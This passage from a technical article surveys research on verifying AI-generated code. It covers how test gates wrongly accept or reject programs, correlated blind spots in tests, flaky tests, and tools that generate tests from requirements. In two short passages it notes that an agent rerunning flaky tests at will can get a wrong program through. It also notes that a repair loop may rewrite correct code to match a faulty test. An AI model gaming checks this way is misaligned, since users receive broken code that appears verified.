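| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
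| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 38% |

The correct share stays the same from attempt to attempt for any one task, but it falls over the whole set because the easy tasks pass early and mostly hard ones are left. With unlimited attempts, 716 tasks end with a correct program and 284 with a wrong one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after the second attempt. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

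The measured results were similar. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. This calculation includes the harm from bugs but not the cost of computing time. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the risk grew more slowly with each attempt, so more attempts were worthwhile when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

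The models are dated, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so newer models have one too, though it is higher. Later work takes this ceiling as given and studies how best to use a limited budget. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites the ceiling as the reason the number of attempts matters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) first measures a checker's errors, then decides how far to rely on it and how to divide the budget between new attempts and further checks. It also accounts for a checker's tendency to repeat its mistakes when run again.

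### Why ten tests do not multiply their power

If ten independent tests each passed 30% of wrong programs, about six in a million wrong programs (0.3<sup>10</sup>) would pass all ten. Real tests let through far more, because wrong programs that pass one test often pass the next too.

The version of `remove_duplicates` that also sorts its result is a simple case. Suppose the requirement says to keep the original order, but the programmer writes every test with a list that is already in ascending order. Of the 300 wrong programs in the first example, let 60 be wrong only because they sort, and let each test pass one in eight of the other 240. One test then passes 60 + 30 = 90 programs, which is the 30% assumed earlier. Two tests pass about 64, and ten pass 60. In general, if a share s of the wrong programs lies in a blind spot common to all the tests, and each test independently passes a share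 b of the rest, then n tests pass

$$a_n = s + (1-s)\,b^n$$

With *s* = 0.2, more tests of this kind cannot bring *a* below 0.2. The correct share of accepted code rises from 88.1% with one test to 91.7% with ten, and stays there. A single test with [4,2,3,2,1] would reject all 60 remaining wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues found a real example in HumanEval. The task is to return only the positive numbers in a list, and one model wrote this:

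```python
def get_positive(l):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. More lists of whole numbers would not have exposed the error, but a list containing 2.5 does, because the function returns 2.

In *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much further tests add. They tested programs that a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, wrote for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The first test removed 88.9% of the generated code, measured by length. Three tests removed 92.9% and ten removed 93.4%. A shortage of wrong programs left to catch cannot fully explain the small gains. Even if everything that survived ten tests was correct, the first test had passed about 5% of the wrong code. Three independent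 tests that each passed 5% of the wrong code would have left about 0.01% of all the code for later tests to catch, but tests four to ten caught 0.5%, about fifty times as much.

In the same experiments, the "false positive rate" for randomly chosen tests was 86.3% with one test and 60.1% with ten for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 79.6% and 51.2% for one with 3 billion. These figures are probably the share of wrong programs among those that passed. They cannot be a in the formula, because the programs passed only about 6% and 10% of the tests on average, so a single random test must have rejected most of the wrong ones. If so, more than half of the code accepted by ten tests was still wrong, because these models seldom wrote correct programs and the wrong programs that passed one test often passed the others.

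Which test came first made little difference. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that wrong generated code tends to fail broadly and not just on rare inputs, so almost any test catches most of it. It therefore makes sense to run a few tests first. They estimate that running ten tests on 100,000 programs costs $0.69, while running the full suite costs $28. A program that fails one test also fails the suite, so a gate can run the full suite only on programs that pass the first few tests and still accept the same programs as if it had run the suite on all of them.

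To catch the remaining errors, adding a different kind of test helps more than adding another of the same kind. On MBPP, going from three tests to ten raised the share of code removed from 27.6% to 37.9%, a much larger gain than on CodeContests. The later tests probably came from the extended version of MBPP, which other researchers built to catch errors that the original three tests missed. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses an agent to search for inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs. On a puzzle about removing neighbouring pairs of numbers for the highest score, one such input exposed a wrong program that had passed the whole benchmark suite.

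Blind spots can also come from the request itself. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models programming tasks containing a false premise. A model that had read the same premise wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. Using more than five of these tests did little to reduce how often the method chose a wrong program when a correct one was available. On MBPP, even the largest number of tests helped only modestly. Stroebl and colleagues used only human-written tests and left open what would happen with generated ones. When the same misunderstanding shapes both the code and the tests, s is large and writing more tests does not reduce it.

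### When the gate refuses correct code

The model can make up for false rejections by trying again until a correct program passes, but only if each correct program has some chance of passing. False rejections look almost harmless in the formula, and Stroebl and colleagues treat them as the lesser problem because the model can retry. Retrying doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. When the shop wants [1,3,4] and the test expects [1,2,3,4], every correct program fails on every attempt, and only wrong programs can pass.

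An average value of r hides this difference. Suppose again that p = 0.70 and a = 0.30, and that the model tries until a program passes. If each correct program has a 5% chance of being rejected, 88.1% of tasks end with correct code. If instead 5% of tasks have a test that rejects every correct program, and the other tests reject no correct programs, 84.2% of tasks end with correct code. The overall false rejection rate is 5% in both cases.

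Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether tests that reject every correct solution arise in practice, but their own data suggest that they do. They dropped 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a comparison function that raised errors on very large numbers. They also dropped 29 MBPP tasks and 14 HumanEval tasks in which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. The gate would have falsely rejected those programs, so the study's value of r = 0 is partly a result of dropping tasks.

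When a test is faulty, people also tend to blame the code first. The 2026 study *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild old software. While building and auditing its tests, the researchers found 28 defects in them. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. In a product, the same mistake means that someone spends time debugging a program that works. In a repair loop, the model receives a false failure message and may change correct code until it matches the faulty test.

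Many false rejections come from tests that are stricter than the requirement. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an example from mathematics: a widely used checker searches for "The answer is" followed by a number, and marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently. A test rejects correct code in the same way if it checks for the exact text of an error message, or for a particular list order when the requirement doesn't specify one.

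It is sometimes unclear whether a rejection is false. One HumanEval task is to write a function that filters and sorts a list of strings. A generated program raised an error on an empty list, but the extended tests required it to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues count the program as wrong, but they note that these benchmarks often don't specify how to handle such cases. A test for an unusual input lowers a if the requirement determines the correct output, but otherwise it may raise r without lowering a.

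This risk grows with the size of the suite, because a program has to pass every test. If each test independently rejects a correct program 0.5% of the time, ten tests reject about 5% of correct programs and a hundred reject 39%. Shared causes make the total smaller, just as they do for false passes. Still, a test that catches no new errors can add false rejections.

### Unstable tests

A test is unstable, or flaky, if the same program sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. The result may depend on a network connection, a random number, the time of day or the speed of the machine. Time limits are a common cause. Stroebl and colleagues allowed each program one second per test or four times as long as the reference solution took, whichever was greater. A correct program that runs close to such a limit can pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one.

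An unstable test can raise both error rates, depending on how the programmer deals with it. Suppose a correct program fails such a test in 2% of runs for reasons unrelated to the code. A wrong program, whose fault depends on the order in which two operations happen to finish, passes in 40% of runs. The rule for repeated runs then decides which mistake is more common:

| Rule | Correct programs refused | Wrong programs accepted |
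|---|---|---|
| Run once | 2% | 40% |
| Accept if any of three runs passes | 0.0008% | 78.4% |
| Accept only if all three runs pass | 5.9% | 6.4% |

Many teams follow the second rule and rerun a failed test until it passes. This almost eliminates false rejections, but it nearly doubles the false passes, and an agent that can rerun the tests as often as it likes will eventually get this wrong program through. Requiring three passes is safer for faults of this kind, but it rejects more correct code. If the cause is in the test, it is better to remove it, for example by using fixed random numbers or replacing the network with a local stand-in, because then neither rule is needed. Rerunning a test until it passes does the most harm when the cause is in the program, because it discards the occasional failures that are the only evidence of the fault.

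## Generating tests from a written requirement

A test derived from a written requirement is a short program that fails until someone writes the feature. To write one, a programmer has to work out what the requirement means, choose inputs, determine the expected results, decide how the test will call the code, and check that the test first fails because the feature is missing. A model can do some or all of these steps instead.

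### From a sentence to a failing test

Suppose the shop's final request for a list of customer numbers is "Remove every number that occurs more than once, and keep the others in their original order." This sets three requirements: numbers that occur more than once must disappear entirely, numbers that occur once must stay, and those that stay must keep their order. The original request, "remove duplicates", left the first and third open.

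The obligations then need inputs, both ordinary ones and ones near a boundary, where the required behaviour changes. Here it changes between one occurrence and two. The empty list is another boundary, because no list is shorter. It helps to think of a plausible wrong program and pick an input that exposes it:

| Input | Expected result | A wrong program that this input exposes |
|---|---|---|
| [4,2,3,2,1] | [4,3,1] | Keeps one copy of each number |
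| [5,5,5] | [] | Drops a number at its second occurrence but adds it again at the third |
| [3,1,2] | [3,1,2] | Sorts the result |
| [] | [] | Reads the first element without checking that there is one |

The expected results follow from the three obligations, so nobody has to run a program to find them.

He, Chen and Cao (2026), in *From What to How*, used a similar procedure to build DesBench, a benchmark of 30 small Java projects. For each functional requirement, they wrote five or six test cases in plain language, giving the inputs, the starting conditions, the expected output and the condition to check. They first had to make the requirements more exact, for instance by specifying the date format and whether a limit is inclusive. If a rule applies "within 30 days", a boundary test will try day 30, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the rule still applies on that day.

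The next step is to connect the cases to code that may not exist yet. The programmer chooses a module, a function name and the form of the arguments, and writes the test as if the function were there:

```python
import pytest
from mailing import remove_duplicates

@pytest.mark.parametrize("numbers, expected", [
    ([4, 2, 3, 2, 1], [4, 3, 1]),
    ([5, 5, 5], []),
    ([3, 1, 2], [3, 1, 2]),
    ([], []),
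])
def test_remove_duplicates(numbers, expected):
    assert remove_duplicates(numbers) == expected
```

The first run stops with an import error, because `mailing` has no such function. That failure reveals nothing about the expected results, since a test with absurd ones would stop at the same line. A stub that returns its argument unchanged gets past the import:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
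    return numbers
```

Now the first two cases fail at the assertion, which is the right reason. The last two pass because returning the list unchanged is correct for them. They are still useful, but the programmer has to try other wrong programs to see them fail. One that returns `sorted(numbers)` fails the third case, and one that begins by reading `numbers[0]` crashes on the fourth.

### Asking a model for the tests

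Older test generators such as EvoSuite start from finished code and search for inputs that run as many of its lines as possible. Their tests can record what the program does but can't check it against the requirement, because the generators take only the code as input. A language model can generate tests from the written requirement instead.

Alagarsamy, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Text-to-Testcase Generation*, where they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write tests from descriptions of methods. They collected tests from 91,000 open-source Java projects, used file and method names to match each test to the method it checks, and added the comment describing that method. This gave them 163,000 description-test pairs. On five other projects, the fine-tuned model wrote about 7,000 tests, of which 78.5% were "syntactically correct"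 and 67.1% agreed with the description. The first figure covers more than syntax, because over half of the rejected tests had assertion errors.

Special training now matters less. In one study a year later, an unmodified GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 tests for web pages, and all of them had valid syntax. But a limitation of the training data is still relevant. Its descriptions were programmers' comments on existing methods, with known names and argument types, and a customer's request is rarely as exact.

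He and colleagues asked seven models to write acceptance tests from functional requirements, which are closer to a customer's request. The tests covered about as much of the code as hand-written ones, which ran 80% of its lines. But the models also received the reference implementation and could copy names and even expected results from it, so the tests were not derived purely from the requirements. Coverage also doesn't show whether a test would reject a wrong program, because a test can run a line without checking its effect. The models also tended to put too many cases into one test method. In Java's usual testing tool, the first failed assertion ends the method, so the later cases never run.

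### Scenarios first, scripts second

A model can also write Given/When/Then scenarios first and then turn them into test code, so a product owner who can't read code can correct the scenarios in between. Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues built a tool for each step and tried both at Critical TechWorks, a software company in the car industry (*Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, 2025).

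The first tool, AutoUAT, takes the title and description of a user story, which is a short statement of what a user wants and why. One story was for a switch that lets users allow or forbid the collection of usage data. AutoUAT wrote four scenarios. Two covered turning the switch on and off, as the story described. The other two required the switch to stay where it was and an error message to appear if the server failed. The story didn't mention server failures, and the user who submitted it commented that the scenarios led the team to design an error screen.

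Extra scenarios of this kind are useful as questions for a reviewer. If nobody reviews them, they become requirements that came only from the model, and a gate will reject a program that handles the failure in another sensible way. Staff used AutoUAT 166 times in two months, answered a feedback question 65 times, and called the result useful in 62 of those answers (95%). People who disliked the result may have been less likely to answer.

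The second tool, Test Flow, receives the story, the scenarios and the HTML code of the web pages, and writes a script for Cypress, a program that operates a page as a user would. Ferreira and colleagues checked the scripts for 13 stories from an online shop, with one test case for each of 50 scenarios:

| Outcome | Test cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as generated | 30 | 60% |
| Usable after a minor fix | 4 | 8% |
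| Usable after regeneration with more information | 12 | 24% |
| Discarded | 4 | 8% |

A minor fix meant less than one line of code and under two minutes of work. The 12 regenerated cases were the largest group of failures, and they failed because the stories and scenarios lacked context. Fifty cases from one company are too few to give exact rates, but the distribution suggests that better descriptions would help more than better scripting.

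A published example shows how the second step can change a requirement. The scenario requires the first section of a product page to be open when the page loads. The generated script checks this, but also checks that the section's heading is "Produktdetails". That word isn't in the scenario, and the model probably took it from the page. If the shop renames the heading, the test will fail even though the section still opens as required. In a second scenario, the customer clicks an arrow, but the script clicks the heading next to it.

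Test Flow also needs the finished page, because a script has to refer to each button by its identifier in the HTML. The team can write the scenarios before the code, but it can write the scripts that early only if it has already agreed on the identifiers. In one case, the scenario required the shop to disable a button, but the page hid it instead. Ferreira and colleagues count this as a defect that the test found.

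*Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (Siddeeq, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing scenarios for whole requirements documents, using four documents with 107 requirements. The first simply prompted GPT-4o-mini for acceptance criteria. The second, part of a system called Timeless, grouped the requirements into broad capabilities, or epics, wrote scenarios for each epic, and then went back to fill gaps. Timeless produced 119 scenarios, compared with 71 from the simple prompt. Four researchers who didn't know which method had produced which scenarios rated the Timeless ones higher, especially for completeness (4.31 against 3.50).

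The two methods covered almost the same share of the requirements, 94.3% and 92.9%, according to an automatic measure. It counts a requirement as covered if it is similar enough in meaning to at least one scenario. For one document, the simple prompt produced only seven scenarios, yet they counted as covering 17 of 20 requirements. This similarity shows that a scenario is about the same subject as the requirement, but a scenario with the wrong expected result would score just as well.

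Timeless had two weaknesses as a source of acceptance tests. About 10% of its scenarios matched no requirement, while the simple prompt produced no such scenarios. Its instructions also called for at least one failure or edge case per feature, but a keyword search found one in only 67.0% of features. The simple prompt reached 81.2% without that instruction, perhaps because its features contained more scenarios each. Someone who needs tests of refusals and errors should therefore check for them one obligation at a time.

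### Reproducing a bug before anyone fixes it

A bug report is also a requirement, since it describes what the program does and what it should do instead. A test derived from it should fail on the current code and pass after the fix. Researchers call this fail-to-pass behaviour, and they can check it on old bugs that developers have already fixed.

Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024), in *TDD-Bench Verified*, assembled 449 such bugs and feature requests from Python projects. They started with the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and dropped 7 whose environment they could not rebuild and 44 whose own tests did not behave as expected. The model sees the report and the old code, but not the fix. The score for each issue also takes account of how much of the fix the tests run:

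$$\text{score} = f \times \frac{d + a}{D + A}$$

Here f is 1 if at least one test fails on the old code and all pass on the new, and 0 otherwise. D and A are the numbers of lines the fix deletes and adds, and d and a are how many of those the tests run. If a fix deletes 2 lines and adds 8, and a reproducing test runs 1 of the deleted lines and 7 of the added ones, the score is 8/10. A test that does not reproduce the bug scores 0, however many lines it runs.

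Ahmed and colleagues' method, Auto-TDD, calls a model three times. The first call picks an existing test file, the second predicts which functions the issue concerns, and the third writes a new test and chooses where to put it. The existing file solves much of the interface problem because it already contains working imports and set-up code. With GPT-4o, 23.6% of the tests went from failing to passing.

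*SWT-Bench* (2024) applies the same rule to a similar set of issues. According to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), the main differences are that TDD-Bench Verified filters its issues more strictly and runs only the new tests, whereas SWT-Bench may run whole test files. SWT-Bench also has a subset drawn from SWE-bench Verified, in which *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) counts 433 usable issues. The best method that Ahmed and colleagues found in earlier work on the smaller Lite subset reached 19.2% in 2024. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, now reaches 62.4% on the Verified subset with GPT-5-mini. The differences between the subsets are too small to explain this gap.

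Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, tested newer models on 340 issues in eight programming languages. MOpenHands is a version of OpenHands for several languages:

| Agent and model | All | Python | Java | C++ | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% | $1.15 |
| MOpenHands, Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.9% | 67.5% | 37.5% | 42.5% | $0.62 |
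| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 56.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | $0.44 |
| MOpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 62.5% | 45.0% | 42.5% | $0.02 |

Every model did better on Python than on the whole set, so the many Python-only results are probably higher than models would achieve in other languages. But each language has only 40 to 45 issues, so a single issue changes its score by more than two percentage points.

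The results also show that a test failing on the old code is only limited evidence that the tests are right. With Claude Opus 5, at least one test failed on the old code for 303 of the 340 issues. For 270, at least one of those failing tests passed after the fix. The whole set of tests passed after the fix, which is the condition for success, for only 222. A programmer who uses such tests before the fix exists can check only whether they fail on the old code. For about a quarter of the 303 issues that met this condition, the tests would later reject the correct fix.

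Generated tests often go wrong for reasons outside the sentence being tested. A report about Day.js, a JavaScript library for dates, gave the exact input and expected output, but the bug appeared only when the code ran at a certain time with certain plugins switched on. In a test of ripgrep, a search tool, the agent expected line numbers in the output without turning on the option that prints them. In another project, the agent wrote a good test, then edited it to satisfy the project's style rules, and the edited test no longer triggered the bug. Kusama and colleagues recommend rerunning a test after every revision.

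Filippelli and colleagues sorted 435 failed tests by cause. Mechanical problems, such as a broken environment or a wrong call to a library, caused 258 of the failures, and faulty inputs, assertions or test logic caused 158. Only 19 came from misunderstanding the requirement. GPT-5-mini, the stronger of the two models, had a higher share of these misunderstandings, 15 out of 227 failures, because it made fewer of the simpler mistakes. The categories also overlap. One test classed as having a wrong assertion checked for an empty list because the model had inferred too much from a request to fix an index error.

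AssertFlip, another tool in the study, avoids many mechanical failures by first writing a test that passes on the faulty code, and so describes the wrong behaviour. It then reverses the assertion. Because the first version ran to the end, the imports, set-up and calls must work, so only the assertion can make the second version fail. With GPT-5-mini, 17.1% of AssertFlip's tests failed the evaluation, compared with 39.2% of those from OpenHands. But AssertFlip produced far fewer tests, so it solved fewer issues overall, 45.5% against 62.4%.

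Even imperfect tests can help select correct patches. In *SWT-Bench*, the same agent wrote both the patches and the tests. Keeping only the patches that made a failing test pass doubled the share that were correct.

Some issue reports are too vague to test directly. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of issues lack essential elements, such as steps to reproduce the problem or a way to tell whether it is fixed. Before writing any code, the system therefore has an agent explore the project and rewrite the issue as a structured requirement under nine headings, including the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour, the environment and the likely cause. REAgent then generates a patch and ten test scripts, and accepts the patch if it passes all ten. Otherwise, another agent looks for a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity in the requirement, and the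 process repeats, up to four times.

One issue about how Django, a Python web framework, handles .Z files did not name their encoding. An agent working from the issue alone guessed "Z" and wrote a faulty patch. REAgent's requirement included the correct file type, `application/x-compress`, and the resulting patch was right.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, REAgent solved 46 of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 35 for the best competing methods. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 21 of 100, compared with 11. Kuang and colleagues checked the tests against the developers' fixes. When they simply asked a model for test scripts, 10% to 16% were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. After four rounds of REAgent, 30% to 56% were correct.

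In most settings, more than half of the scripts were still wrong. When scripts are this unreliable, a rule that demands ten passes out of ten can easily reject a correct patch. REAgent therefore softens the rule by submitting the patch from its best-scoring requirement if no patch passes every script. By the end, the tests only rank patches rather than act as a gate. They still contribute, since the share of solved issues fell by 7.7 percentage points on average when Kuang and colleagues replaced them with a model's opinion of the requirement. Replacing the agent's exploration of the project with a simple text search lowered the share by 9.5 points, while dropping the nine headings lowered it by only 3.3. The gain thus came more from collecting missing facts than from the format. The requirement also includes, under one of the headings, a proposal for which code to change and how, so a wrong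 diagnosis can mislead both the patch and the tests.

### Postconditions and property-based tests

The methods so far produce single examples. A model can also write a postcondition, which has to hold for every input. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on HumanEval, which includes the duplicates task. GPT-4 generated postconditions for both readings of that task's ambiguous description. A postcondition states a reading exactly, but somebody still has to confirm that reading is the intended one.

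Asking GPT-4 to cover less of the described behaviour made its postconditions more reliable but weaker. When it was asked to capture the whole behaviour, 63% of the postconditions accepted the reference implementation on all tests, and these correct ones rejected 85% of a set of wrong programs. When it was asked for just one aspect, 77% were correct, but those rejected only 52%. The kind of condition made an even greater difference. Almost half of a large sample included a check of the result's type, such as whether it is a whole number. These checks caught only 14% of the errors that a model had made naturally, while conditions that required part of the result to equal a calculated value caught 82%.

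Endres and colleagues then used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Generated postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs they considered, the "one in eight" that Lahiri reports. In one of these bugs, a function that wraps text sometimes produced lines that were too long. Its documentation gave a maximum width, and GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line of the result may exceed that width.

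The figure of one in eight combines results from two models and two prompts, with ten postconditions from each combination for every function. The best combination caught 47 bugs (9%), and its prompt included the faulty code. Given only the comments and surrounding context, GPT-4 caught 35 (6.7%). A postcondition can catch a bug only when an input triggers it, and here the developers' own tests supplied those inputs. In the best combination, 73% of the postconditions compiled but only 39% accepted the repaired function, so nearly half of those that compiled would have rejected a correct program. These are results for GPT-4 in 2023, and current models should do better, but a postcondition still needs testing before it is used in a gate.

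Property-based testing supplies the missing inputs. A tool generates many inputs at random and checks the same conditions on each. In Python, the usual library is Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from mailing import remove_duplicates

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 5)))
def test_any_list(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(list(numbers))
    for x in result:
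        assert numbers.count(x) == 1
    for x in numbers:
        if numbers.count(x) == 1:
            assert x in result
    positions = [numbers.index(x) for x in result]
    assert positions == sorted(set(positions))
```

The two loops are the postcondition for the second reading. The last two lines also rule out a wrong order and repeated numbers by checking that each number in the result comes from a later position in the original list than the number before it. The function receives a copy of the list so that it can't alter the one used for the checks.

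Designing the generator takes as much thought as writing the conditions. Five numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 5 contain a repeat about 91% of the time. If they were drawn from all 32-bit integers, only about two lists in a billion would contain a repeat, and a function that returned its input unchanged would almost certainly pass. Libraries such as Hypothesis help by favouring some inputs over others, but they can't determine which inputs matter to the shop.

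### Hidden state, missing interfaces and vague goals

A postcondition describes one call, but many requirements involve several. If a program puts 5 on a stack and then takes the top element off, it should get 5 back, but checking either operation's result alone can't confirm this. Testing the rule that no customer may receive the same newsletter twice also takes two calls, with a record kept between them. An example-based test can set up that history, and a Given line is the natural place to state it. Endres and colleagues also left out conditions on the errors a function should raise. TOGA, an older tool that predicts such errors for generated test inputs, caught 37 bugs that their postconditions missed, while the postconditions caught 59 that TOGA missed, and only five bugs were caught by both.

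Newer work addresses state with class invariants, conditions that must hold for a data structure before and after every operation. Lahiri describes ClassInvGen, which generates them for C++ and outperforms both a direct prompt and Daikon, a tool that infers conditions from a program's runs. VeriStruct used formal proof to verify nearly all the functions in 11 modules, including linked lists and hash maps. These results may not carry over to a company's rules for refunds or newsletters, which are seldom defined as exactly as textbook data structures.

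A requirement that doesn't specify an interface causes trouble mainly for new features. A bug report usually concerns an existing function, but a request for a new export could produce `export_customers`, `customers_to_csv` or a command with no public function. If the tests and the code come from separate prompts, the names may not match, and a correct program will fail when the tests try to import it. To prevent this, the requirement can state the public names and both prompts can include them, or the tests can use something that already exists, such as the command line or an agreed file format.

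Requirements with no definite result are the hardest to test. "The import should be fast" can't be tested until somebody adds numbers, such as 10,000 customers in under five seconds on the office server. A model asked for a test will readily make up these numbers, and the test will look as exact as any other, but the shop may be content with a minute or need the import done in one second. No assertion can test a goal such as "easy to use", so the shop has to watch people use the program.

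## Deciding the expected result and checking the tests themselves

A model writing a test can choose any input, but it has to guess the expected result. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write tests from descriptions of Python functions, then ran each test on the benchmark's own solution. Only 35% to 70% of the tests passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. GPT-5-mini had the highest pass rate and Gemma, a small open model, the lowest.

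The researchers also examined 100 of the wrong tests. In 28, the test required behaviour that the description did not specify, such as sorting a list in place when the function only had to return a sorted list. Another 27 came from misreading the description's logic or edge cases, and 19 from calling a library incorrectly. In 12, the description was unclear. Acceptance checks built from such tests would reject correct programs, so the expected results need to be confirmed by another source.

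### Three authorities

| Who or what decides | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Knows what the program is for | Slips on unusual inputs and has time for few questions |
| A reference program | Answers any number of inputs | Rarely exists for a new feature and may itself be wrong |
| Agreement among models | Needs neither a user nor existing code | Favours the commonest reading, right or wrong |

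The code under test is not on the list, because a model that reads faulty code may copy the fault into the expected result.

A reference program is the most convenient source of expected results when one exists, such as when new code replaces old, but its errors are hard to notice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, the study in which agents rebuilt old software, describes a reference program that recorded events one cycle later than its specification required. The expected results came from that program, so checking the program against them could not reveal the error. The researchers found it only when three models independently produced identical logs, all one cycle earlier than the reference program's. They now recommend adding a few expected results worked out by hand from the specification.

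When a user asks for something new, no reference program exists. Lahiri argues that only the user can then say whether a specification is correct, which makes the user's attention the scarce resource.

### Asking the user: TiCoder

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, tries to settle the meaning of a request with as few questions as possible. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced it, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tried it with programmers. It works in five steps:

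1. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests from the same request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. It asks the user whether that test is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.
5. It discards the programs that contradict the answer and returns to step 3, up to a fixed number of questions.

For the third step, let G<sup>+</sup> be the remaining programs that pass a test t, and G<sup>−</sup> those that fail its assertion. Programs that crash count in neither group. The test's score is

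$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|,\,|G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|,\,|G_t^-|)}$$

or 0 if both groups are empty. An even split scores 1, and either answer then removes half of the programs. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0.

Suppose a model has written ten programs for the request to remove duplicates. Five keep one copy of each number, four drop repeated numbers entirely, and one drops them and also sorts the result. The model has proposed three tests:

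| Input and expected result | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] gives [1,2,3] | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| [4,2,3,2,1] gives [4,3,1] | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

TiCoder shows the second test to the shop's owner, who rejects it because the shop wants only its one-time buyers. TiCoder then discards the five programs that keep a copy. Of the remaining five, four pass the third test and the one that sorts fails. The owner approves this test, so TiCoder discards the program that sorts.

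The first question was useful even though the model's expected result was wrong, because TiCoder only needs guesses on which the programs differ. A test that the user approves also remains as a regression test, as long as nobody changes it later. Lahiri and colleagues, using an early Codex model and a simulated user, obtained at least one correct test for 87% of MBPP tasks after an average of 1.7 questions.

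If the test makes no sense, for example because it takes the square root of −4, the user can answer "undefined" and TiCoder discards nothing. In a second variant, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output. TiCoder then discards every program that returns anything else, which removes more programs than the rejection alone.

TiCoder depends on differences among the candidate programs. If they all share an error, every test scores 0, and the scores don't favor the question that would expose it. After the last question, TiCoder ranks the remaining programs by how many of the generated tests they pass, so unconfirmed tests still influence which program comes first.

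### TiCoder with real and simulated users

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 people who knew Python. Each person did three short tasks from the MBPP benchmark, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. The correct program came from the benchmark, and the four faulty ones came from GPT-3.5. The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked whether two generated tests should pass and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked what the outputs should be.

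| | All five programs | Judging two tests | Supplying two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and the lower mental load with both kinds of question were statistically significant. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

The shorter list of programs explains only part of the improvement. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five programs, and 33% or 25% of the time with the three or four left after correct answers. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. One participant without tests struggled to ask what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they made up an example, while participants with tests could point to one.

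The 84% figure comes from only 15 people and three tasks. The researchers also chose tests that each caught one or two of the faulty programs, which a model's tests will not always do. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study lists nine of the 15 as working in academia.

In one task, the function had to return the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the test with [1,2,4,6] and the result 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result themselves answered 3. People found it easier to recognise the right answer than to produce it, though some might also have approved a test that expected 3. Such a mistake removes every correct program from the list of candidates, so users need a way to skip a question when they are unsure.

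To test TiCoder on all of MBPP and HumanEval, Fakhoury and colleagues simulated the user by answering its questions with each benchmark's reference solution. A model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for each task. According to the study's abstract, pass@1 rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five questions. The gains in the detailed results are smaller, averaging 33.5 points across the seven models in the variant that supplies outputs, and between 16 and 22 points for the two versions of GPT-4. The abstract's figure may leave out the three chat models, since the abstract mentions only four models and the study's four non-chat models average 43.9 points.

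Most of the gain came from the first question. On MBPP, GPT-4-32k's score rose from 67.1% to 84.8% after one question and to 85.8% after five. That is close to the maximum possible score of 87.4%, because the remaining tasks had no correct program among the 100 candidates.

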